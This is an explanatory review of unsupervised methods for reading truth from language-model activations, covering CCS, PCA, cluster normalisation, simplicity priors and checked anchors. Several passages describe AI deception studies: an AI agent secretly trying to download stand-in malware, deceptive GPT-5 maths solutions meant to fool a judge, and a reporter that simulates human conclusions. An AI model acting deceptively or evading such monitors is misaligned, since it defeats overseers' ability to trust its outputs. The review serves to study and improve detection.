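When several labellings satisfy the constraints equally well, the one a search returns depends mainly on *salience*, meaning how strongly a feature shows in a model's activations or predictions. It also depends on the wording of the prompt and the starting point of the search. On ordinary benchmarks the correct answer is often the most salient feature, so methods such as CCS can score well. To test what these methods find when it isn't, researchers have built datasets in which another feature is more salient.

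### How much accuracy the consistency loss adds

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the difference between the two halves of each contrast pair and labelled each question by which side of zero it fell on. PCA averaged 69.2% accuracy and a related method 69.8%, against 71.2% for CCS. Scott Emmons pointed out that these simpler methods achieve about 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy without using its loss, and concluded that most of the performance comes from the contrast pairs. These percentages slightly overstate how well the simpler methods do, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. They achieve 91% and 93% of CCS's improvement over guessing.

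Farquhar and colleagues largely agree with Emmons. They found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, and took this as a sign that the consistency condition has little effect.

But PCA is less indifferent to consistency than it looks, as Laurito and colleagues show with a little algebra. Let X and Y be the totals for the yes and no halves of a pair along some direction. After centring, each averages zero over the dataset, so PCA looks for the direction with the largest average of

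(X − Y)² = X² + Y² − 2XY.

The first two terms are large when the totals are far from zero, which resembles the confidence term of CCS. The last term adds to the sum when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles the consistency term. Exchanging X and Y in any pair does not change the sum, so PCA has the same ties as CCS.

PCA also explicitly favours large differences. Suppose the halves of each pair have totals of 1 and −1 along the direction for truth, and 3 and −3 along a direction for what the ferry company would announce. The squared differences are 4 and 36, so PCA picks the direction for the company's announcements. CCS could compensate for small differences with large weights, but it usually starts with small weights and takes a limited number of steps, so it probably tends to find the larger difference too.

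### Adding a distraction

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving each method another consistent labelling to find besides the correct one. They used three language models, the largest being the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and ran each method from 50 random starting points. In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the texts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of the others.

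The unsupervised methods were accurate on the original reviews, but with the extra words their accuracy on Chinchilla fell to chance (50%). PCA and k-means (which sorts points into two clusters) separated the Banana texts from the Shed texts instead. CCS also did this with 100% accuracy in many runs, but not in others. The runs differed only in their random initial weights, so those weights determined which labelling CCS returned.

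The effect depended on the model and the task. When Chinchilla had to identify the topic of a text, PCA and k-means found the right answer, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the added word. The added word had less effect with T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions. With T5-11B, an otherwise similar model without that training, every unsupervised method was close to chance on the topic task, although a probe trained with labels could solve it. A supervised probe can therefore find a feature that is encoded too faintly for an unsupervised one to find. ICM's failure to find the sun rule in pairs of poems may be a similar case.

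Adding "Banana" to the end of half the entries in a dataset is unrealistic, so the second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it stated that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not the review's sentiment. This time CCS did so from nearly every starting point. T5-FLAN-XXL was again resistant, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar result.

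Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation than that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Each text contains Alice's verdict and, at the end, the word "positive" or "negative" that distinguishes the two halves of the pair. If Alice said "positive", the two words match in the positive half and differ in the negative half. If she said "negative", the reverse is true. A probe that detected only whether the words matched would therefore give the halves opposite scores and reproduce Alice's opinion perfectly. The experiment shows that an unsupervised search can prefer a rival labelling, but it is weak evidence about simulated beliefs.

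The third experiment used prompts that did not directly state an opinion about each text. The task was again to identify topics, and the prompt contained a few worked examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the text was about a company. It also included an explanation that Alice disliked capitalism and would always give the wrong answer about companies. On new company texts, almost half of the CCS probes trained on Chinchilla gave Alice's answer instead of the right one, although they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer.

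Word matching cannot explain this result, but the prompt makes it hard to interpret. One half of each pair ends by reporting that Alice chose option 1, and the other that she chose option 2. A probe that tracked whether this report was accurate would identify Alice's choice but not the topic, so the researchers would have counted it as following her opinion. The result may also be fragile. T5-FLAN-XXL remained accurate with the modified prompt, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in three other models.

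### The wording of the prompt

Rewording the prompt can change the result, even without an added distraction. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla to judge answers from TruthfulQA using three prompts. The first only asked whether the answer was true. The second also told the model to read each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths, and the third attributed those instructions to a Professor Smith. Accuracy was worst with the first prompt, especially for PCA and k-means. The other two models tested showed no such systematic difference.

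In a similar experiment by Laurito and colleagues on Mistral-7B, the prompt seems to have changed how much correctness stood out, while correctness stayed about equally readable. On another dataset with many misleading claims, PCA's accuracy rose from 66% with the simple prompt to 79% with either of the other two, and CCS's rose from 66% to 73% and 76%. A probe trained with labels had 81% accuracy with all three prompts. These results count against the explanation that the instructions led Chinchilla to judge the answers more carefully and so improved its opinion, though the evidence comes from a different model.

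Someone with labelled test questions can pick the prompt that works best. Someone without them has no principled way to choose.

### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues proposed a repair for distracting words such as "Banana" and "Shed", which appear equally in both halves of a pair but can still interfere through exclusive-or features. Suppose the gap between the yes half and the no half along some direction is 5 in texts that end in "Banana" and 3 in texts that end in "Shed". Ordinary centring subtracts the average gap of 4 from every pair, leaving 1 for the Banana texts and −1 for the Shed texts, which separates them perfectly. If truth contributes only 0.5 or −0.5 along another direction, the added word is more salient than truth.

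Cluster normalisation centres each cluster of similar pairs separately. If it puts the Banana texts in one cluster and the Shed texts in another, it subtracts 5 from the first and 3 from the second. This removes the distraction completely, so truth is the larger difference.

The clustering must not sort the pairs by their correct answers, or centring would also remove the information about truth. Laurito and colleagues therefore cluster the average of each pair's two activations. If truth shifts the true and false halves by equal amounts in opposite directions, it cancels in the average. The method assumes that these averages contain no information about which answer is correct. Laurito and colleagues write that this assumption seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation.

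On Mistral-7B, the repair worked well against random words and less consistently against Alice's stated opinion.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary centring | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

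Alice's opinion also had a different effect on Mistral-7B than on Chinchilla. It brought most CCS probes down to chance, but only a few learned to report what Alice thought. In the three-prompt experiment, cluster normalisation changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not distinguish what a model knows from what a simulated character would know.

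### More realistic distractions

The strongest current evidence comes from the 2026 study by Canavan and colleagues. They tested CCS, PCA and several ways of prompting a model without correct labels, including the bootstrapping method that had nearly matched ICM. They also tested "easy-to-hard" probes, which learn from labelled examples of an easier task, in this case judging whether one number is larger than another.

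In the first set of experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model saw a maths problem with two solutions, one of them correct, and had to decide which was better. The researchers then added one of three cues to a solution chosen at random:

- **Sycophancy:** the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.
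- **Punctuation:** one solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
- **Tense:** one solution was in the past or future tense. Most methods stayed within 2 points.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer did the most damage because it was the most salient cue. This fits the results, but it risks being circular if the only evidence of the cue's salience is the damage it did. Laurito and colleagues define a salient feature as a direction of high variance. Measuring that variance before training any probe would make the explanation testable.

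Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA in the professor experiment, possibly because it forms clusters from the average of each pair's two halves. If the professor agrees with the first solution, the half that favours that solution agrees with the professor and the other half disagrees. A feature for agreement would therefore take opposite values in the two halves and cancel in their average, as truth does. Clustering could remove this feature only if the model also encoded, in both halves, which solution the professor preferred. The method is best suited to distractions that the halves share, and other people's opinions are often not shared in this way.

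### When the question asks for something else

A prompt can also specify one of two features that are both present. Canavan and colleagues tested this with LIAR, a set of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, using separate labels for accuracy and political leaning that were uncorrelated. When they asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. Every method except combinations of many PCA directions still did so when they asked whether the statement was factually correct.

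Part of the problem may be that the model lacks the relevant information. An 8-billion-parameter model can often encode which side a statement comes from without encoding whether it is accurate, and no search can find information that the model does not contain. Missing information would explain poor accuracy, but not why the methods found labellings that answered a different question from the one in the prompt.

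The same thing happened with comments from a news site, which should have been easier for the model. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Someone using these methods on a real task would have no correct labels to compare with and might never notice that the labels were for the wrong question.

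### Training sets with mostly one answer

CCS and PCA both rely on centring, so they should do worse when most of the training set has the same answer. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in a set of maths problems from 0% to 100%. When all the training solutions were correct, both methods did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected. But when all of them were incorrect, both did as well as with the balanced set, or better.

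Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. Centring may remove only the average difference between true and false. Wrong solutions differ in how obviously wrong they are, and this variation could still lie along the direction of truth, while correct solutions might vary less in how correct they look. The task was also to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, and shifting all the scores by the same amount would not change the ranking.

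A test of detecting malicious code was less encouraging. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands from an AI agent that was either doing its assigned task or secretly trying to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. Canavan and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence ranks above a randomly chosen malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

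When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The imbalance could not affect this probe because it learned only from comparisons of numbers. On the 8-billion-parameter model it scored only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 there with a balanced training set.

Authorship was also an accidental clue in these sequences, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A method could have scored above chance by detecting the difference in style, without recognising malicious commands, so even these modest scores may be too high.

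### Questions without a correct answer

Consistency constraints also push a method to label statements as true or false even when they are neither. To test for this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions, such as the view that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect solutions low and opinions in between.

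They measured this with a quantity called relative confidence. Let G be the scores for the maths solutions, P the scores for the political opinions, and X an equal mixture of the two. Then

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X),

where Var is the variance. Suppose that half the solutions score 1 and half score −1, so their variance is 1. If every opinion scores 0, the mixture has a variance of ½, and relative confidence is 1, the best possible value. If the opinions also score 1 or −1 in equal numbers, the mixture has a variance of 1, and relative confidence falls to 0.5.

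No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 0.6 on the larger Llama model, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions. Their predictions were about as confident for political opinions as for arithmetic. A supervised probe did much better after training with a target of 0.5 for every opinion, so the activations contained the necessary information.

CCS failed on the mixed dataset. Its scores mainly separated the maths solutions from the political opinions, evidently because the source of a statement was more salient than its truth. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that few real datasets would combine such different material.

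### Combining several predictors

If the most salient feature is the wrong one, a less salient one may be right, so Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 predictors, using either random probes or the leading PCA directions. In one version, they added the predictors one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the combination so far on at least half the examples. This keeps the predictors from cancelling each other out, but if most of the early ones favour the wrong feature, they determine which later ones are reversed.

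Another version used labelled examples from the easy task to set the weights. A predictor with an AUROC of 0.9 on those examples got about 55 times the weight of one with 0.5. The researchers also trained a probe to minimise the sum of the CCS loss for the difficult task and an ordinary supervised loss for the easy one. They hoped the unlabelled examples would show which features matter in the difficult task, and the labelled ones would exclude irrelevant features.

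These combinations sometimes helped, but none was reliable across the challenges. On the political statements, combining PCA directions was the only approach that favoured accuracy over political leaning. Rescaling the predictors so that their scores varied equally, a plausible way to stop the most salient ones from dominating, made performance worse in the professor experiment.

The study did not test training the model itself on the labels it produced, or consistency constraints richer than those in CCS and bootstrapping. But it covers enough methods to suggest that the problem is not specific to CCS.

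### How many candidates there are

Collin Burns, the first author of the original CCS paper, argued soon after it appeared that a method returning the wrong feature would be less worrying if the model had only a few plausible candidates. For most questions, it is useful for a language model to represent what is true and what a person would say, but representing what Bill Gates in particular would think is of little use unless the text calls for it. On this argument, a search could list all the features that behave like truth, and a little more information would identify the right one.

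Burns guessed that this would take one to three bits. Each bit is the answer to one yes/no question, so three bits can distinguish eight candidates. Burns thought that even ten bits, enough for 1,024 candidates, would make little difference. Ten bits would still be far fewer than the 600 needed to specify an arbitrary labelling of 600 questions.

Burns also suggested where the extra bits could come from. On questions too hard for people, a feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 50%, while a feature for the model's own knowledge should give probabilities near 0% or 100%. This would work if people were reliably uncertain about what they do not know, but many hold confident opinions on questions they cannot answer, and a good simulation of them would reproduce that confidence.

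An experiment by Fabien Roger seemed to show that there are many candidates. Roger ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new probe to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On a model trained to answer questions, accuracy fell only from 92% to 91% after the first direction was excluded, and it stayed nearly as high after twenty rounds. Farquhar and colleagues cite this as evidence of more than one knowledge-like classifier.

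But different directions can give the same labels. Suppose a model represents every true statement by the numbers (1, 1, 1) and every false one by (−1, −1, −1). Each of the three numbers is a perfect probe, and the three probes produce the same labelling even though their directions are perpendicular. Roger's first two probes were wrong on only 8% and 9% of the questions, so they must have agreed on at least 83%. Roger also found that removing a single direction, the one from the average false statement to the average true one, reduced the accuracy of all probes to about chance. The twenty probes probably detected much the same distinction along different directions. They could still have disagreed on questions where experts and the public differ, but these datasets were not designed to test that.

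*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 16 models and found that the direction for "is true" is not the exact opposite of the direction for "is false". Even a single concept of truth may therefore occupy several dimensions, which is another reason to be wary of counting directions.

The disagreement is partly about what it means for a model to have a feature. Farquhar and colleagues reply that representing many people's beliefs helps a model predict text. That is a good reason for a model to be able to infer what each person thinks, but Burns's claim concerns the features that a model represents for almost every question, whether or not the text mentions anyone's opinion. A model could be able to simulate a thousand people and do so only when the prompt requires it. However, much of the text on the internet doesn't identify its author, so a model might need to represent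 several possible authors at once.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would choose many groups whose answers they know, and questions on which those groups disagree with each other and with the facts. They would then present the questions without mentioning any group and test how many of the groups' sets of answers a probe can read from the same activations. The test would have to use new questions and topics, because a probe can easily learn something that merely correlates with those answers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes this problem even for probes trained on correct labels, and reports a case in which the result depended on whether statements were affirmative or negative. Finally, the researchers would check which of these labellings an unsupervised search returns.

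Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared the activations for closely matched true and false statements in 14 small models. Without any labels, the dominant direction of difference gave a main axis for truth, but not which end of the axis meant true. This seems to give Burns some support, since only one bit was left undetermined. The support is limited because the pairs were designed to differ mainly in truth, so a direction representing other people's opinions was unlikely to dominate.

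*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reviews earlier work that found linear representations of a model's own beliefs and of other people's. These findings suggest that a model can represent at least two viewpoints at once, as both Burns and Farquhar would expect.

The most informative recent result, from *Persona Perspectives* (2026), suggests a possibility that neither side emphasised. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee trained probes on uncontroversial true and false statements, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama model without special instructions. They then told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and applied the same probes to 360 statements about subjects such as climate change and election integrity.

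The probes mostly remained accurate on ordinary facts, although the accuracy of one kind fell from 97% to 88% with the conservative instruction. For controversial claims that liberals tend to endorse, the median probability of "true" from a standard linear probe was 86% without instructions, 98% with the liberal instruction and well below 50% with the conservative one. The medians for two other kinds of probe were also well below 50% with the conservative instruction. But even with that instruction, the probes classified many claims that conservatives tend to endorse as untrue, and the model itself rarely denied climate change.

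A model may thus use roughly the same direction for whichever viewpoint it is expressing. If so, there could be very few truth-like directions, as Burns expected, but still a great many labellings that a probe might read from them, as Farquhar and colleagues feared. The extra bits would have to specify a context as well as a direction. Kozlowski and colleagues did not test whether the liberal answers could still be read elsewhere in the model while it was responding as a conservative, so their experiment does not show how many viewpoints a model represents at once.

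## Whether simplicity favours the true labelling

If salience decides which consistent labelling a search returns, one remedy is to break ties by simplicity instead, choosing the labelling with the shortest description among those that satisfy the constraints. Simplicity plausibly favours the truth over scattered errors, because truths follow from regularities in the world, while people go wrong in many unrelated ways that should take longer to describe. But a systematic mistake can have a description as short as that of the truth, or shorter.

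### Counting the bits in a mistake

The *description length* of a labelling is the number of bits in the shortest instructions that reproduce it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that at most 2ᵏ rules can have a description of k bits or fewer. A thousand independent claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings, so at most one labelling in 2⁸⁰⁰ can be described in 200 bits or fewer.

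Suppose each claim is about the harbour on a different day, such as "the tide is rising at noon on 4 July". A rule that gives all the correct labels takes 200 bits, 30 of them to adjust for summer time. We can compare the true labelling with two rivals, one with random errors in 5% of the labels and one from a resident who always forgets about summer time.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) splits a description into the bits for a rule and the bits for the labels once the rule is known. The true labelling needs only the rule. With random errors, we must also record where the rule fails, which costs on average

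−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.286 bits per claim.

The forgetful resident's labelling needs no such list, because leaving out the adjustment reproduces every mistake.

| Labelling | Share of labels wrong | Bits for 1,000 claims | Bits for 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0% | 200 | 200 |
| Random errors | 5% | 486 | 3,064 |
| Summer time ignored | about 10% | 170 | 170 |

All three labellings satisfy the negation constraint if each negated claim gets the opposite label. Simplicity rules out the labelling with random errors, and does so more firmly as the list grows. But it also favours the resident's labelling over the true one, even though the resident's has about twice as many errors as the random one.

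An even shorter labelling marks every claim true and every negated claim false. It takes only a few bits and also satisfies the rules for "and" and "if", since all the claims could be true together. So adding simplicity to the constraints is not enough. The labelling also has to help describe something we have observed, such as the harbour's records or the text people write about the harbour.

### When a human's answer is easier to describe

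*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers simplicity as a tie-breaker in a case like that of the engineer who checks code. An AI system predicts what a camera will show, and a second program, the reporter, answers questions by reading the system's internal state. One possible reporter translates what the system represents into human terms. Another works out what a person watching the video would conclude. If all the training answers are correct, both reporters fit them equally well, and a penalty on complexity selects the simpler one.

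A preference for simplicity can favour the translator at first, but favour simulating a person's conclusions as the system's model becomes more detailed. The simulation needs a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a mapping from the system's representations to human concepts. The model of human reasoning has a fixed size, but the mapping can grow with the system. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room, and the system represents the room as rigid bodies, then as molecules, then as atoms. Each step makes the translation longer, until the simulation is shorter.

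Christiano and colleagues admitted that the physics example is unrealistic. It shows that simplicity could favour the human's answer, but not that it does so in any existing model. They were more hopeful about penalising computation time, because a translator can reuse work that the system has already done. They found ways this might fail too, but could not rule out that it would succeed on some training set.

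### The choice of description language

The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. If the language had a single symbol for "adjusted for summer time" and no short way to write "unadjusted", the true labelling of the tides would have a shorter description than the resident's. For this reason, Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, concludes that description length is not a robust measure of how simple a hypothesis is. The philosopher John Norton, whom Sterkenburg discusses, argues that description length guides us to the truth only if we have chosen a language in which truths are short.

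Sterkenburg nevertheless defends a preference for simplicity, without assuming that the world is simple. A learner that can choose from a very rich set of rules will find one that fits its labelled examples by luck. If it trades some fit for simplicity, using a measure of simplicity fixed in advance, its error on those examples is a reliable guide to its error on new ones, so poor performance can at least be detected.

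This defence doesn't apply to a search without labels. The guarantee links two error rates, and we know neither without labelled examples. We would find the mistakes in the forgetful resident's rule by checking a few hundred claims, but in a search without labels we have no checked claims.

### Training on right and wrong solutions

Whether real models favour truth over error is partly an empirical question. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on text containing both correct and incorrect solutions to the same maths problems. In the main experiments, each of 5,000 problems appeared with one solution of each kind. One problem was to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In the random condition, the incorrect solution had an arbitrary error in one step, giving 2x + 11, for example. In the coherent condition,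 the incorrect solutions to all problems of the same type used a single false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which here gives 2x + 5.

Krestnikov then compared the probability a model gave to the correct solution with the total probability it gave to all the wrong solutions the error-generating program could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution half of the combined probability.

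For the model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0% against random errors, and 59.4% on a separately constructed set of problems. Against coherent false rules, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across model sizes. Most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter, which raises their probability. When both solutions had the same length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%. The models therefore assigned modestly more probability to correct solutions than to random errors, but essentially no more than to consistently false solutions.

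The smaller models in the main experiments did not show even this modest preference. On the other set of problems, it appeared in models with at least 12 million parameters. Small models are hard to assess this way because a model that cannot do the algebra spreads probability over wrong solutions whether or not it prefers them.

Researchers usually compare the correct solution with only one wrong solution, which exaggerates a model's preference for it. Suppose a model has learned only frequencies and gives 50% to the correct solution and 10% to each of five errors. Against any single error, the correct solution has a share of 50/60, or 83%, and wins every comparison. In Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models, the correct solution had a share of 77.6% against the one error that had appeared in training, and won 87.4% of the pairs. Relative to a 50% baseline, these figures overstate the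 preference three- to fourfold.

The same splitting of probability among different wrong answers can help someone who only wants the most probable answer, because the true answer can rank first even without any preference for truth. But a true-or-false claim has only one wrong label, so the probability of error about it cannot be split.

Scattered errors did badly even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the training frequencies would give the correct solution 20%, but it received 36.1%. Coherent errors did well when they were common. When 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it preferred it in 90% of pairs. These comparisons are fair because each problem had only one false solution.

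Krestnikov found a similar lack of preference for truth in ordinary prose. Some models were trained on a mix of unaltered Wikipedia paragraphs and paragraphs in which a fixed scheme replaced each name with another. They preferred the true version of a new paragraph in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs.

### Errors that a model can predict

A false system can be more complicated than one rule and still be predictable. In another experiment, the wrong answer to a multiplication was the right answer plus a number from a fixed table of ten. In the easiest version, the last digit of one of the multiplied numbers determined which entry to add. If the table had +6 for the digit 2, the text would always give 90 for 12 × 7. Other versions used the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn. For comparison, Krestnikov also chose errors at random, or by a calculation, using all the numbers, that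 no model learned.

The scoring used the same kinds of wrong answer in every case. These are the results for models with 474 million parameters:

| What determined the wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 54.9% |
| Calculation that no model learned | 54.8% |
| Sum of three digits | 48.8% |
| Sum of two digits | 49.2% |
| One digit | 43.4% |

The correct answer was about five points above 50% when the error was random and seven points below when it depended on one digit. The contrast persisted in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

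The 43.4% may mean that the models became less sure of the correct answer rather than that they moved towards the false system. The correct answer still had a share of 65.1% when compared with only the wrong answer that the digit selected, and the 43.4% was low because the models put probability on other wrong answers. The random and one-digit experiments also used different problems, so the models may not have learned multiplication equally well in both.

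Models favoured the correct answer over one simple false rule. Krestnikov built false rules that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. Against the rule with one constant, the correct answer's share was 62.6% in the smallest model and 55.6% at 86 million parameters. This rule allowed only one wrong answer to each problem, so a split among several wrong answers cannot explain the result. It is unclear why models favoured the correct answer over this rule but not over the others.

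If models favoured whatever had the shorter description, the correct answer's share should have risen as the false rule grew longer. At 86 million parameters, it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% for the four rules. A related experiment assigned problems at random to several false rules. Recording which rule applied takes 1 bit per problem with two rules and 3.3 bits with ten, yet the correct answer's share fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. These models were very small, so some of the fall may reflect their poor algebra. Both experiments had looked like support for the theory because the pairwise measure rose in each.

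Krestnikov originally claimed that the preference for truth grows with the description length of the false system, but has withdrawn that claim. Compression is now only a possible interpretation. The shares seem to follow whether a model can predict the error. An error that depends on one digit is both easier to predict and shorter to describe than a random one, so this experiment cannot separate the two explanations. All the clean measurements come from formal maths, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

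### Which prior gives the best guarantee

Qiu and colleagues address the problem of choosing a language differently, by using a pretrained model. If the model gives a labelling probability P, a suitable code can describe that labelling in about −log₂ P bits. Their measure of coherence, the logarithm of a joint probability, is therefore the negative of this description length.

They study a learner that has N checked labels and chooses a labelling by its accuracy on them, minus a penalty for length:

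penalty = √[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

Here L is the description length in bits and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, every labelling's overall accuracy is within this penalty of its accuracy on the checked labels. With 1,000 checked labels and a 5% risk, the penalty is about 15 percentage points for a 20-bit labelling and 45 for a 200-bit one. The penalty grows without limit as the number of checked labels approaches zero.

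The guarantee is tighter if the labellings that tend to be correct also have short descriptions. Qiu and colleagues model the correct labelling as a random draw from some process that generates the data. The average description length of such a draw is

(unpredictability of the process) + (extra bits because the prior differs from the process).

The choice of prior affects only the extra bits, which disappear when the prior matches the data-generating process exactly. This is the idea behind their theorem that, among all priors for this kind of penalty, the one closest to that process gives the best worst-case guarantee. They recommend pretrained models because these have learned from the largest available sample of data.

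In the theorem, accuracy therefore means agreement with whatever the process produces. Suppose the process is people writing about the tides, and 70% of them forget about summer time. The table compares a prior that matches these writers with one that favours the truth.

| Prior | Bits for the mistaken labelling | Bits for the true labelling | Average over the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% mistaken, 30% true | 0.51 | 1.74 | 0.88 |
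| 10% mistaken, 90% true | 3.32 | 0.15 | 2.37 |

The first prior is better by the theorem's standard, and it makes the mistaken labelling the shorter one. If the data reflect what people believe, the best prior favours a labelling that also reflects those beliefs.

Text contains more than opinions. A model also trained on the harbour's daily log might predict the log better by learning about summer time, and Qiu and colleagues expect models that reason well to detect conflicts that are not obvious from the training text. That would help with mistakes whose consequences are recorded, but not where the only records are the judgements of people who share the mistake.

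Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem shows only that a pretrained prior maximises a lower bound on accuracy, and only when δ is extremely small. A method with the best lower bound may still be less accurate than another in typical cases. They did not compare their penalty with other kinds of penalty. The theorem also assumes checked labels. They conjecture that a search for coherence alone would do as well, because the pretrained model has already absorbed enough correct answers, but they offer only a heuristic argument for this.

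Qiu and colleagues compared priors in an experiment on eight chat models. They measured how closely the coherence of a model's answers to research questions tracked its rating on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. As the model supplying the prior grew larger, this relationship improved most for priors with only pretraining, less for those with additional training in reasoning, and least for those further trained on human preferences. They interpret this as evidence about truthfulness, but users also vote for style, and eight models is a very small sample.

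### Honest and deceptive solutions

The best evidence for the simplicity proposal is their test with GPT-5's maths solutions. Deceptive solutions fooled the 0.6-billion-parameter judge when it scored them one at a time, but when it scored solutions in groups, the honest ones gained more probability than the deceptive ones. In terms of description length, this gain is the number of bits saved by describing the solutions together instead of separately.

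The proposal would predict this result if honest solutions share methods and facts, so that each makes the next easier to describe, while invented errors have less in common. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a deceptive solution must also avoid true statements that would expose it, so it fits badly with related work. Such a weak judge could detect the difference between honest and deceptive solutions that it probably could not have checked, which is encouraging because people will be in the same position with more capable systems.

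However, the test measured the bits saved by describing solutions together, whereas the proposal is to choose the shortest total description, and the two can favour different groups. Suppose five honest solutions take 900 bits each when described separately and 4,300 in total when described together, while five deceptive ones take 840 each and 4,100 together. The honest group saves 200 bits and the deceptive group only 100, but the deceptive group has the shorter total description. This could have happened in the actual test, since the judge found the deceptive solutions more probable individually, and Qiu and colleagues report only the savings.

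The deceptive group might have saved as many bits as the honest one if GPT-5 had applied a single false method to all five problems. Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the signal would detect deception that arises naturally or is trained into a model.

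## Checked examples: how many are needed and where they must lie

A preference for short descriptions can favour a simple mistake over the truth, so we need something outside the labelling to choose between them. An *anchor* is a label or check whose correctness we establish independently of the consistency constraints, for example by looking at the bridge. Anchors identify the truth among a set of candidate labellings exactly when every rival disagrees with at least one anchor, because that disagreement rules the rival out, while a rival that matches every anchor fits our checks as well as the truth does.

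We earlier labelled four claims about the harbour town by correctness, by common belief and by sentiment. The claim that the lighthouse is the oldest in the country is false, but it is pleasant and most people believe it, so checking it excludes both the common-belief and sentiment labellings. Checking whether storms have sunk ships near the harbour excludes only the sentiment labelling. Checking whether the harbour wall is about to collapse excludes neither, because all three labellings mark that claim false.

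The number of anchors we need depends on the constraints. Under negation alone, n contrast pairs need n anchors, because an unchecked pair can take either answer. Under full logic, correct labels for the k atoms settle every statement built from them. Three atoms give 128 pairs of a proposition and its negation, so full logic reduces the number of anchors from 128 to three. Fewer than k anchors cannot be enough in every case, since m yes/no answers distinguish at most 2ᵐ worlds, but one anchor sometimes settles several atoms. For example, learning that "the bridge is closed and the ferry is running" is true settles both atoms.

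Pairwise implication helps less than full logic. Suppose we know that the bridge is closed and that the ferry is running. Three of the twelve labellings that respect negation and implication remain, and two of them mark the conjunction of these two claims false.

Also, logic reduces the number of anchors needed only when statements share atoms. Whether one film review is favourable has no logical bearing on the next, so 600 reviews are 600 atoms. We would still have to check all 600 after adding rules for "and" and "if".

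### Choosing anchors at random

We rarely have a list of rivals that would let us pick the most revealing checks. But random checks work well if the rivals are few and make enough mistakes. Suppose there are M rivals, each wrong on at least a fraction ε of the items, and we check m items chosen at random. A given rival survives all the checks with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). The probability that at least one of the M rivals survives is therefore at most M × e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, we need

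m ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 1,000 rivals, an error rate of at least 5% and a 1% risk of failure, this gives (6.908 + 4.605) / 0.05 = 230.3, so 231 anchors are enough.

| Rivals | Each wrong on at least | Anchors for a 1% risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5% | 132 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 231 |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 369 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1,152 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 11,513 |

Multiplying the number of rivals by a thousand adds only 138 anchors, but rivals that err a fifth as often require about five times as many anchors. For 1,024 candidates, 231 random anchors are again enough, which gives some support to Burns's view that ten bits would not be much harder to supply than three. Rivals with error rates below ε may remain, but choosing one by mistake reduces accuracy only slightly.

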